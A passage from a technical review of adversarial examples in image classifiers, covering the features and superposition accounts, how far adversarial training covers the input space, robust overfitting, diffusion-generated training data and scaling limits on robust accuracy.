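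### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker doesn't need useful features. He attacked one network, f, while using ten others, fᵢ, trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Each step moves the image in the direction

−( ∇L(f, x, target) + average over i of ∇L(fᵢ, x, y) )

The first term makes the attacked network, f, more confident in the target class, and the second keeps the other ten networks confident in the correct label, y. The attack therefore has to use weaknesses that only f has. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with the resulting images, at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

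| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds on its own network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Attack transfers to a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Retrained network gives the correct label on clean images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Retrained network gives the next-class label on clean images | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The perturbations fooled the network they were made for almost every time, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Engstrom and colleagues replied that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer to other networks or give new ones anything useful to learn, as their account of transfer predicts.

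That is fair, but the result still limits the features account. Even if a network stopped using every fragile feature it shares with other networks, an attacker could apparently fool it within the usual perturbation budget. The PGD column also weakens the reply that networks trained on the next-class set learn the perturbations in preference to the visible content. They did in the original experiment, but in Nakkiran's L∞ version they gave the next-class answer more often than the correct one.

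Nakkiran also built a problem with no fragile features. Every image is entirely black or entirely white, with pixel values of −1 or +1, plus random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel. One label in ten is wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But he trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, and a change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. The fully trained network was fragile because fitting the wrong labels required it to assign different labels to nearly identical images.

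### How common each kind is

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many ordinary attacks depend on features that networks share. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and measured how much each attack changed the copies' average output. They then divided this change by the typical difference in output between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the copies also respond to the attacked image as they would to one from another class, and a value near 0 means the attack exploited a quirk of one network.

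At the smallest perturbation budgets, many of the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network exploited quirks. At larger budgets, most of them changed features that the copies also used. Adversarial training protected against attacks that exploited quirks. It also meant that attackers needed a larger budget, about 32/255 on CIFAR-10, to manipulate shared features.

The two kinds of attack also responded differently to small image changes. The researchers randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured the images, as they had during training. Afterwards, 95.1% of standard PGD examples kept their wrong label, while 3.9% of examples made by Nakkiran's method kept theirs and 85.7% returned to the correct label.

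This is the best available estimate of how the two kinds mix, but it treats transfer between copies as evidence that an attack involves useful features, so it can't independently test whether useful features cause transfer. Copies with the same architecture could also share a weakness unrelated to the data.

### Leakage of visible features

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised a different problem with the random-target set. A robust feature in this set, such as the colour of the sky, starts out unrelated to the new labels, but the attack may push it very slightly towards the target class. A new network could learn from these slight pushes and do well on clean photographs without using any fragile feature.

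To measure this, Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier and trained a linear model on the random-target set using only those features. The model reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which matches the original paper's result for ImageNet, but that paper's CIFAR-10 result was 63.3%. A more complex model might extract more from the same features, so 23.5% is a lower bound on what leakage can explain.

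On the next-class set, the same method reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Robust features in that set strongly indicate the original class, and a slight push toward the new class can't outweigh them. Engstrom and colleagues say they created the next-class set partly for this reason. The random-target result is therefore weak evidence for non-robust features, and the account rests mainly on the 43.7% result.

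### Is the definition of a non-robust feature empty?

Nakkiran calls the formal definition of non-robust features vacuous. He argues that every data distribution has such features under this definition, and that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart with the same value on all natural data.

A non-robust twin is easy to build from any robust feature of MNIST digits by adding a million times the value of a corner pixel, which is almost always zero. On natural digits, the new feature almost always equals the old one, so it is just as useful. But a tiny change to the corner pixel can reverse it. The new feature therefore fits the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although the corner contains no information about the digit.

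Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, reached a similar conclusion with linear features. For a feature that measures an image along one direction, usefulness under an L2 attack is

E[ y·f(x) ] − ε/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the data along that direction. Usefulness can't exceed 1, so every linear feature is non-robust if the data vary by less than ε along it. Goh compared trucks with frogs in CIFAR-10 and found that the main directions of variation were either robust or not very useful. He could still make useful, non-robust features in two ways. One was to add up many weak, fragile features, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The other was to mix a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one.

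For instance, one feature might have usefulness 0.6 and σ = 5, and an unrelated one usefulness 0 and σ = 0.05. An equal mix of the two, rescaled to variance 1, has usefulness 0.42, which falls to about −6.6 under a perturbation budget of 0.5. The definition puts this mixture in the same class as the faint patterns that do predict the label.

Nakkiran is therefore right about the definition. It covers all possible functions of the input, so it can't distinguish a fragile signal in the data from a function that behaves badly away from the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the definition doesn't fully capture the intended idea, but argue that the next-class experiment rules out such mixtures. In a mixture, the attack would change only the useless part. A new network would then either learn that part, which doesn't help on clean images, or connect the robust part with the wrong class. The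 same argument rules out the corner-pixel feature.

So the experiment defines useful features better than the formula does. A perturbation contains them if a new network can learn from it to classify clean images. Some perturbations, such as Nakkiran's, fail this test.

The result of the test depends on how the new network learns. Li and colleagues trained networks on images containing only non-robust features, using labels and three self-supervised methods. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned. On CIFAR-10, the method that did worst with these images reached 30.7% of the accuracy it reached with natural images. For robust features, the lowest figure was 79.1%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts useful only for one kind of training.

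That conclusion seems too strong. A faint pattern contributes little to reconstructing an image, so a method that never sees labels could ignore the pattern even if the pattern predicts the label well. The result does show that "useful" here means useful for learning from labels.

### Superposition

The features account describes patterns in the data but explains little about how a network stores them. Networks appear to represent many features as directions in the space of their hidden values. A layer with 20 hidden units has 20 dimensions, so at most 20 directions can be perpendicular to one another. The layer can store more than 20 features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Superposition works because most features are absent from most inputs, so few features interfere with one another on any given input.

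Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1. The layer holds the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. To read feature j, the network takes the dot product of that sum with vⱼ:

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The second term is interference from the other features. If 100 directions are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, a typical overlap vᵢ · vⱼ is about 0.2 in size. One other feature at full strength therefore shifts the reading of j by about 0.2, and the network can learn to ignore readings that small.

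An attacker can activate many features at once. Suppose the attacker spreads a total L2 budget of 0.3 evenly over the 99 features other than feature j. Each one changes by about 0.03, which moves the reading of feature j by about 0.006. If the attacker chooses every sign so that these effects add up, the reading moves by about 0.6, although feature j itself hasn't changed. Using the whole budget on feature j directly would move the reading by only 0.3. With random signs, the 99 effects would typically add up to about 0.06.

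This is the same arithmetic as in the linear cat-and-dog classifier, applied to hidden features instead of pixels. It would also explain why perturbations look like noise, since the features an attacker changes don't need to have anything in common with the target class except overlapping directions.

### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested a link between superposition and adversarial examples in 2022. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this link in both directions with a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them.

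Gorton and Lewis first changed the amount of superposition by varying how often features were active. A network stores more features when each is rarely active, so making features rarer increases superposition. Across 30 networks, those with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable to an L2 attack of 10% of the average input length, except that vulnerability dipped when the network stored features in opposite pairs. Making features rarer also changes the test data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the networks with rarer features look more robust, if anything.

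The researchers then changed robustness by training new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, and these networks stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Some of the robust networks withstood attacks better than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the overlaps also seems to matter.

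Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in such a network. Nobody can measure it directly either, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the hidden values from a small number of active features. Its errors were smaller on adversarially trained ResNet18s, which they interpret as less superposition. But adversarial training might instead leave a network with fewer or simpler features, which would be easier to rebuild whether or not they overlapped.

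In the last stage of the network, clean images activated an average of 126 features and PGD images activated 351, which fits the idea that attacks activate many additional features. Images attacked with the single-step fast gradient sign method activated only 128, so not every attack causes a large increase.

### Sufficient but not necessary

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026), first released in October 2025, controlled superposition more tightly. In its task, each input number is evidence for one class and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence, so the researchers could recompute the correct label after any perturbation. A linear network had to compress k classes into m hidden units before answering.

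When the network had as many hidden units as classes, 1,000 attempts at each budget tested produced no adversarial examples. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. Attacks succeeded when the network had fewer hidden units than classes. When one class's direction was forced to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between other classes did not change that class's inputs.

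They also derived the best L2 attack from class j to class k:

δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

W is the matrix that maps the input to the hidden units, and wₖ is the direction the network uses to read class k. PGD found attacks that closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is less surprising than it sounds, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores. It is much weaker evidence than the absence of adversarial examples without compression.

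The formula also gives an explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. If one network's hidden directions are a rotated copy of another's, the rotation cancels out of the formula, so both networks have the same best attack. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often inputs occurred together, which determines how the network arranges its directions. When inputs were independent, networks with different random starts arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs occurred in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When all classes followed one shared pattern, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

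The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. The researchers placed a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer and measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's effect on the other classes' scores. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two hidden units and 0.16 with ten. Part of this difference follows from the design, because with two hidden units all ten scores depend on the same two numbers. Without the narrow layer, increasing weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, reduced the representation's effective dimension from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

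These correlations describe the form of an attack but not how large it must be to succeed. Undefended networks without a narrow layer are also easy to fool, so overlaps between class directions can't be the whole cause. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

### Which features adversarial training drops

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect the two accounts. He hypothesized that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less overlap. He used the same small network as Gorton and Lewis but decided in advance which features were robust. He multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6.0 and the other 70, which he called non-robust, by 0.2.

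Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 features at all four levels of sparsity he tested. At two of those levels, ordinary training dropped none.

Much of this result follows from the set-up. The attack budget is 10% of the average input length, and the strong features account for almost all of that length. At the highest sparsity tested, the budget is about 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attacker can therefore overwhelm any weak feature, and the network loses very little accuracy by ignoring it. Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels from the range in which adversarial training consistently dropped more features than ordinary training. The network only reconstructs its input, so there are no labels for a feature to predict. The experiment shows that the proposed chain of causes is possible, but not that it operates in image classifiers.

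### Which accounts compete

In toy problems, each proposed cause can produce adversarial examples by itself. The two-number example has a fragile, useful feature and no superposition. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, the data contain no fragile signal, and the vulnerability comes from compression. In the example with black and white squares, wrong labels and overfitting are enough. None of these can therefore be the only cause of adversarial examples, but researchers still dispute how much each contributes for real photographs.

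Several of these accounts are compatible. The data can contain fragile features while superposition determines how a network stores them. Nakkiran's adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks also fit the account of Melamed and colleagues, in which the weakness comes from each network's random starting weights.

The stronger versions of these explanations conflict. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the data and to the norm that limits the attacker. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps. Gorton and Lewis seriously consider that superposition may be the primary cause. If it is, a network with enough room to store every feature separately should be mostly robust. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, that network should still be easy to fool, because it would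 still use the fragile features.

The next-class experiment favours the features account. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the experiment's perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. But if a perturbation made the first network classify a cat as a deer only by activating unrelated features that overlap with "deer" in that network, a new network would learn to associate those unrelated features with deer. That shouldn't help it much in recognising real deer unless it developed similar overlaps.

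A direct test would vary both causes. Researchers could extend the task of Stevinson and colleagues by adding, for each class, a faint input that accurately predicts the label. They would train four kinds of network, with and without the faint inputs and with and without enough hidden units to avoid superposition, and measure the smallest successful attack on each. If the networks with faint inputs and enough hidden units were robust, superposition would be the main cause in that setting. If they were as fragile as the networks with too few units, the main cause would be the faint, predictive features. Repeating the next-class experiment with the successful attacks would show whether they contained anything a new network could use. Running the test on photographs would require a way to reduce superposition in a real network without adversarial training, and nobody has one yet.

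## How much of the input space adversarial training covers

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same label throughout a small region around each training image. Nearly all the new images the network classifies after training lie outside those regions, so even an attacker who keeps to the norm and budget used in training can try inputs unlike any the network trained on. How far protection extends to new images depends on the geometry of the data and how much data there is.

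### Balls around points and a tube around the manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, compare the region adversarial training covers with the region where a fully robust classifier must be correct. Under an L2 budget of ε, the permitted changes to one training image form a ball of radius ε, and adversarial training covers the union of these balls. A fully robust classifier must be correct at every point within ε of the data manifold, which is a larger region, like a tube around the manifold.

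Suppose the manifold is a straight line, with training points spaced so that their balls just touch. The balls cover the whole line in any number of dimensions, but they fill 79% of the tube around it in two dimensions, 67% in three, and about 2% in 3,072.

For n training points on a k-dimensional manifold M in d-dimensional space, the theorem says

share of the tube covered ≤ [ π^(k/2) Γ((d−k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1) ] × n εᵏ / vol(M)

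where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The proof compares two volumes:

1. The balls together have at most n times the volume of one d-dimensional ball. Any overlap only lowers the total.
2. At every point of the manifold, the tube contains a (d−k)-dimensional ball of radius ε perpendicular to the manifold. The tube's volume is therefore at least vol(M) times the volume of that smaller ball, provided ε is small enough that these perpendicular balls don't run into one another.
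3. Dividing the first volume by the second gives the bound.

The factor in square brackets is roughly (2π/(d−k))^(k/2), which shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions, d, grows. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, and k = 20 is close to one of Salvatore and colleagues' estimates for photographs of a single class. The factor is then about 10⁻²⁷.

If the manifold is a flat 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 10ε, the balls around CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images cover at most about 7 × 10⁻⁴³ of the tube. Even with a regular grid of images dense enough for the balls to cover the whole manifold, the balls would fill only about 10⁻²⁰ of the tube.

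The share is so small because almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is near its surface. About 95% of the tube around that cube is more than 0.999ε from the manifold. A point that far out is in a training ball only if some training image lies within about 0.045ε of the point on the manifold directly beneath it.

### From volume to vulnerability

Real networks don't behave "arbitrarily" outside the balls, which is the condition under which Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that adversarial examples will probably be easy to find. Training images are single points with no volume, yet ordinary training gives 95% accuracy on new CIFAR-10 photographs. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues keeps 44% accuracy under AutoAttack, on altered test images that almost certainly lie outside every training ball. If its answers there were arbitrary, its accuracy would be close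 to zero.

The theorem shows that adversarial training guarantees very little, though it may protect more than it guarantees. The guarantee is missing even inside the balls, because training against an approximate attack minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*).

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also compare adversarial training with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. For two parallel flat manifolds, they prove that a method that labels inputs correctly only inside the balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points as the nearest-neighbour classifier to label the whole tube correctly. For k = 20, that is about a thousand times as many.

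The experiments used two parallel squares, 2 units apart, in spaces with up to about 500 dimensions. The 450 training points lay on a grid so that balls of radius 1 around them covered both squares, and the test points were those farthest from the training data. A small network trained with PGD at ε = 1 still made errors after changes shorter than 1, and smaller changes were enough as the number of dimensions grew. Training on 6,498 points made the network more robust, but still less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier that used the original 450 points and made no errors.

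This network generalised poorly between the balls, but the task suits nearest-neighbour classification unusually well, and the advantage is less clear on real images. On MNIST, perturbations of 0.5 designed to fool an adversarially trained network reduced its accuracy to zero but left the nearest-neighbour classifier at 78%. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it and left the network mostly unaffected.

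### Replacing the balls with cells

*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) proposed letting the training attack search farther from each training image. Each image has a Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to it than to any other training image. The cells fill the whole space and extend far from the manifold when the data are dense. The attack moves to increase the loss and stops before it gets closer to an image of another class than to its starting image. To save time, it checks only the ten nearest images from each of the other classes. The method needs no preset limit on perturbation size, because the cells are small where classes are close together and large where they are far apart.

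On the parallel squares with 500 extra dimensions, accuracy averaged over all tested perturbation sizes rose from 87% to 92%. On MNIST, the Voronoi network kept 76.3% accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.4, compared with 2.6% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Some loss of accuracy was expected, because that network had trained only on perturbations of up to 0.3. Retraining it at 0.4 narrowed the gap in average accuracy from 14 percentage points to 5. On CIFAR-10 the two methods tied, and the Voronoi network was less accurate on clean images.

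The MNIST result needs some caution because the tests used only the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version, which are much weaker than AutoAttack. Tramèr and colleagues also showed that a perturbation budget of 0.4 is large enough to turn some digits into others, so a network that keeps its original answer may be missing a real change in the digit.

### How many examples robust learning needs

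Counting balls treats learning as memorising regions. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) ask how much data any learning method would need. In their main model, each input has d values and a label y of +1 or −1. The i-th value is yθᵢ plus random noise, where θᵢ is typically about 1 in size and the noise has a standard deviation of around d^(1/4), or about 7 when d is 3,072.

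One labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, but robustness takes more. Leaving out constants, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Use the single example, multiplied by its label, as the weights w of a linear classifier. On a new input, the useful parts of the products add up to about d, while the noise largely cancels.
2. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can shift the score by ε‖w‖₁, as in the cat-and-dog classifier. The noise in the weights doesn't cancel here, because the attacker matches the sign of every weight. The shift is about ε × d × d^(1/4), which exceeds d unless ε is very small.
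3. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. The classifier becomes robust once n reaches about ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that every learning method needs at least about ε²√d / log d examples, so none can do much better. For a fixed perturbation budget ε, robust learning needs more data by a factor that grows roughly as √d, which is 55 for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images. The proof constructs one perturbation per class that works against every learning method given the same training data, so it also provides a simple example of transfer.

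A factor of 55 is far smaller than the coverage argument suggests. In that argument, the number of balls needed to fill the tube grows as d^(k/2), because a method that only fills balls learns nothing about the space between them. The learner in the Gaussian model can instead combine all its examples into one estimate of θ that applies everywhere. Real networks presumably fall between these extremes.

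The number of extra training examples that robustness requires also depends on the data. In a second model, every value is +1 or −1, and a classifier can undo any perturbation smaller than 1 by rounding each value back. One training example is then enough for robust accuracy as well as ordinary accuracy. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a first layer that does similar rounding greatly reduced the number of training digits that networks needed. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

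Experiments with real images also showed that robust accuracy needs more data than clean accuracy. On a collection of over 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network resisted attacks on almost all its training images but on only 47% of test images.

### Robust overfitting

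Training for longer can widen this gap. Ordinary networks usually keep improving on new images, or at least don't get worse, long after they fit the training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks do get worse on attacked test images. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 56.8% accuracy on test images attacked with ten-step PGD shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. With further training, its accuracy on attacked test images fell to 48.6%, even as its accuracy on attacked training images kept rising.

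This "robust overfitting" also occurred on three other data sets and under both common norms. On ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 4/255, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 37.3% to 14.5% by the end of training. Smoother learning-rate schedules only made the decline more gradual.

The simplest remedy was early stopping, which let plain PGD training match TRADES, a newer method that balances clean and robust accuracy and whose reported robust accuracy was 56.6%. TRADES also depended on early stopping, and in a rerun its robust accuracy fell to 49.4% by the end of training. Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point by looking at test accuracy, which slightly inflates the result. Of the other remedies they tried, only adding unlabelled images sometimes beat early stopping, which fits the view that robust training lacked enough data.

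### Why generated images help

Diffusion models can supply that data. They learn to remove noise from images, and can then turn pure noise into new images. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images can produce millions more, which adversarial training then attacks along with the real ones. The classifier sees each generated image only a few times, so it has less opportunity to memorise.

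The table shows CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 that Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) compiled in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, 34 layers | None | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 1 million | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
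| Wide ResNet, 70 layers | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Vision transformer | 50 million | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Vision transformer, plus diffusion features | 50 million | 95.13% | 72.03% |

Network size and training time also vary between rows, so the extra images don't account for the whole gain. Still, the trend is hard to reconcile with the idea that covered volume determines robustness. Going from 50,000 to 50 million images multiplies the number of balls by a thousand, which in the flat-cube example raises the limit on the covered share only from about 10⁻⁴² to about 10⁻³⁹. Yet robust accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points. The extra images must help mainly by improving how the network generalises between the balls.

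A generator trained on the same 50,000 photographs can still help, probably because it has learned how images vary and can produce plausible pictures between the originals. Researchers disagree about how much the quality of those pictures matters. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) got better results from generators whose images were statistically closer to real ones. Huang and colleagues suspect that quality may not be the main factor. They cite evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and found that networks trained on generated images needed slightly fewer directions in their hidden values to classify photographs.

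For the last row of the table, Huang and colleagues also used the diffusion model to train the classifier so that its hidden values on attacked images resembled those of the diffusion model. On ImageNet, the same method raised robust accuracy from 54.34% to 56.42% at a budget of 4/255, for a network that also trained on 4 million generated images.

### How far more computation could go

Bartoldson and colleagues trained over 200 networks on CIFAR-10 to find out whether sheer scale would solve the problem. They varied the number of weights N, the number of training images D and the quality of the generated images, then fitted a formula for the loss. If the generated images matched the real distribution perfectly, the formula would be

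L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

The loss L combines errors on clean and attacked images. Its first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but the constant 0.48 remains. A second fit gives robust accuracy as approximately 1.26 − 0.75L, so robust accuracy would level off at about 90% even with unlimited weights and data. For the best generator in the study, the constant is 0.56 and the limit is about 84%.

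The formula also implied that earlier record-holding networks were too large for their training data. A network less than a third the size of the previous best, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, almost a percentage point higher. The largest run trained a network with 366 million weights on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct. It scored 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, the latter about three percentage points above the previous record.

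Further gains require much more computation. By the fitted formula, doubling both the network and the data from that point would quadruple the computation and add only about 1.5 percentage points. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to the 90% limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Progress since then has been slow. The best RobustBench figure that Bunzel reported in 2026 was 75.28%, less than two points higher.

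The 10³⁰ estimate extrapolates far beyond the largest run, which used a little over 10²¹ operations. The formula also describes only one family of networks and one training recipe, and a better recipe would change its constants. A different formula that fits the same runs gives a limit of about 87%. The evidence for slowly diminishing returns is therefore much stronger than for any particular limit.

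### Attacked images that also fool people

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong, or that some attacked images no longer match their labels. To check, three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong. The three people classified about 64% of these images correctly on average. Assuming they would also have correctly classified all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

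The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that at most one of the four raters gave the original label and none gave it with high confidence. For 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network. Some altered images had clear features of a bird, deer or dog that were absent from the original photograph. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

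The match between the human figure and the predicted plateau is suggestive, but the two numbers measure different things. The human figure depends on which network the attack targeted, and nobody optimised the images to fool people. The raters also misread some of the unaltered photographs, so not all their errors came from the attack. Three raters from the same team are too few to estimate the human figure precisely. Still, the study shows convincingly that some perturbations of 8/255 change what people see, at least when the attack targets a very robust network.

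The ten-step attack used to train these networks also turned one photograph of a horse into a picture that could be either a horse or a dog, so covering the balls around the training images more thoroughly would also teach the networks some wrong labels.

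## Whether adversarial training covers features absent from the training set

A network that trains on clear daytime photographs may later meet fog, and an attacker may rotate a picture when the network has trained only on small pixel changes. Adversarial training covers a tiny share of the space around the data, yet networks carry some robustness over to new images of the same kind. Whether they also carry it over to a feature that was missing from training depends partly on how the feature was missing. There are three cases:

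- An input coordinate never varies. The corner pixels of MNIST digits, for example, are almost always zero.
- The kind of change lies outside the threat model, as a rotation does for a network trained on L∞ perturbations.
- A combination of cues never occurs, although each cue does. A training set may contain stop signs and stickers but no stop sign with a sticker on it.

### A coordinate that is always zero

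Take the linear cat-and-dog classifier again, with score s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b and label y = +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Suppose the last coordinate, xₙ, is zero in every training image. Ordinary training minimises the average of

ln(1 + e^(−ys))

The slope of this loss with respect to wₙ is a multiple of xₙ, so it is always zero. The weight keeps its random starting value, say 0.3. If xₙ rises to 10 once the classifier is in use, the score shifts by 3 for no good reason. (The random slopes off the data subspace that Melamed and colleagues studied arise in the same way.)

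Adversarial training behaves differently because the attacker may change xₙ too. Under an L∞ budget of ε, the worst permitted change lowers ys by ε‖w‖₁, so the loss becomes

ln(1 + e^(−ys + ε‖w‖₁))

The loss now has slope εp · sign(wₙ) with respect to wₙ, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label on the attacked image. Each training step therefore moves wₙ towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, an attack budget ε of 0.1 and an average p of 0.2, each step removes 0.002, and the weight reaches zero after about 150 steps. If xₙ is a pixel value that can't go below zero, the attacker can only raise it, which increases the loss for only one of the two classes, so the weight shrinks at roughly half that speed.

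The pull on wₙ depends on which norm limits the attack. Under an L2 budget, the penalty is ε‖w‖₂, and the pull on wₙ weakens as the weight gets smaller. Under an L1 budget, which limits the sum of the sizes of all the changes, the best attack changes only the coordinate with the largest weight. The penalty is then ε times that weight, so there is no pull on wₙ unless it is the largest.

Once wₙ is zero, no change in xₙ affects the classifier's output, even one far larger than ε. But the classifier has learned only to ignore xₙ. Suppose it decides whether a car drives on or pulls over, and xₙ reports an ambulance siren that never sounded during training. Adversarial training gives the attacked input its original label, so it treats the siren as irrelevant, and the car drives on. The training set contains no information about what a siren means, and attacking its examples can't add any.

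### A unit that never activates

The linear model is unusually favourable, because its slope is the same everywhere, so a penalty near the data fixes its behaviour far away. A single ReLU is enough to break this link. Let a network contain the hidden unit

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

and add 10h to its score. If x₁ and x₂ stay within 0.1 of zero in training, their sum never exceeds 0.2 and the unit outputs zero every time. The slope of the loss is zero for the unit's incoming weights, for its threshold and for the outgoing weight of 10, so training changes none of them. At the input (1, 1) the unit outputs 0.5 and adds 5 to the score, which is enough to turn 88% confidence in one class into 95% confidence in the other.

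Adversarial training with an L∞ budget of 0.1 raises the largest possible sum to 0.4. The unit still never activates, so training leaves its response at (1, 1) unchanged. Even from the most favourable training input, the attacker would need a budget above 0.65 to activate the unit. PGD would still usually fail to activate it, because the gradient through an inactive unit is zero. With a budget of 0.7, only about one random start in 400 around that input activates the unit.

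The same unit also illustrates the third kind of absence. If the training set also includes inputs within 0.1 of (1, 0) and of (0, 1), both cues appear at full strength, but never together. Their sum reaches at most 1.2, or 1.4 under attack, so the unit stays inactive. Someone could use a unit like this to plant a backdoor, or hidden response, in a network.

Weight decay changes both examples because it shrinks even weights that the training data don't affect. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay setting of 0.0005, 200 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 shrink such a weight to about 2% of its starting value. In the linear model, wₙ falls from 0.3 to 0.006 without any adversarial training. In the ReLU example, the outcome depends on whether decay applies to the threshold, which engineers often exempt. If the threshold is exempt, the unit stops responding to (1, 1) once its incoming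 weights have shrunk by a quarter, after about 15 passes. If it isn't, the unit still activates at (1, 1), but its contribution shrinks from 5 to about 0.002.

In a large network, weight decay may not remove an unwanted response to a new combination, because the response can depend on weights that training maintains for other purposes. Decay also has little effect in short training runs. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay setting of 0.1, a thousand steps shrink an unused weight by only 0.1%. These settings are plausible for brief adversarial fine-tuning of a pretrained network.

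Adversarial training can remove an unused response, leave it unchanged, or teach the network to ignore a feature that matters. Experiments are needed to find out which of these happens in real networks.

### Larger budgets than those in training

The mildest departure from the threat model is a change of the same kind but a different size. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at several L∞ budgets and tested each network at every budget with 20 steps of PGD. At a test budget of 8/255, an ordinary network scored 0%, a network trained at 1/255 scored 20.5%, one trained at 4/255 scored 36.6%, and one trained at 8/255 scored 43.1%. Training at 1/255 thus gave real protection even at eight times that budget, though much less than training at 8/255 did.

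They also built a single network that takes the budget as an extra input and uses it to rescale its hidden features. They trained it on budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels out of 255. At the untrained budgets of 5, 6 and 7 levels, it scored 64.0%, 57.6% and 51.4%, each about three or four percentage points above a network trained only at 8 levels.

This is a weak test of whether adversarial training covers absent features, because the new budgets lie between trained ones, and every change of at most 7 levels is already allowed under the budget of 8. The network also has to be given the strength of the attack, which a defender rarely knows, although always giving it "8" reduced its average accuracy across the trained budgets only from 74.7% to 73.1%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, the larger of two architectures reached only 21.8% accuracy at 8 levels, compared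 with 39.6% for a network trained at that budget alone.

### Other norms and rotations

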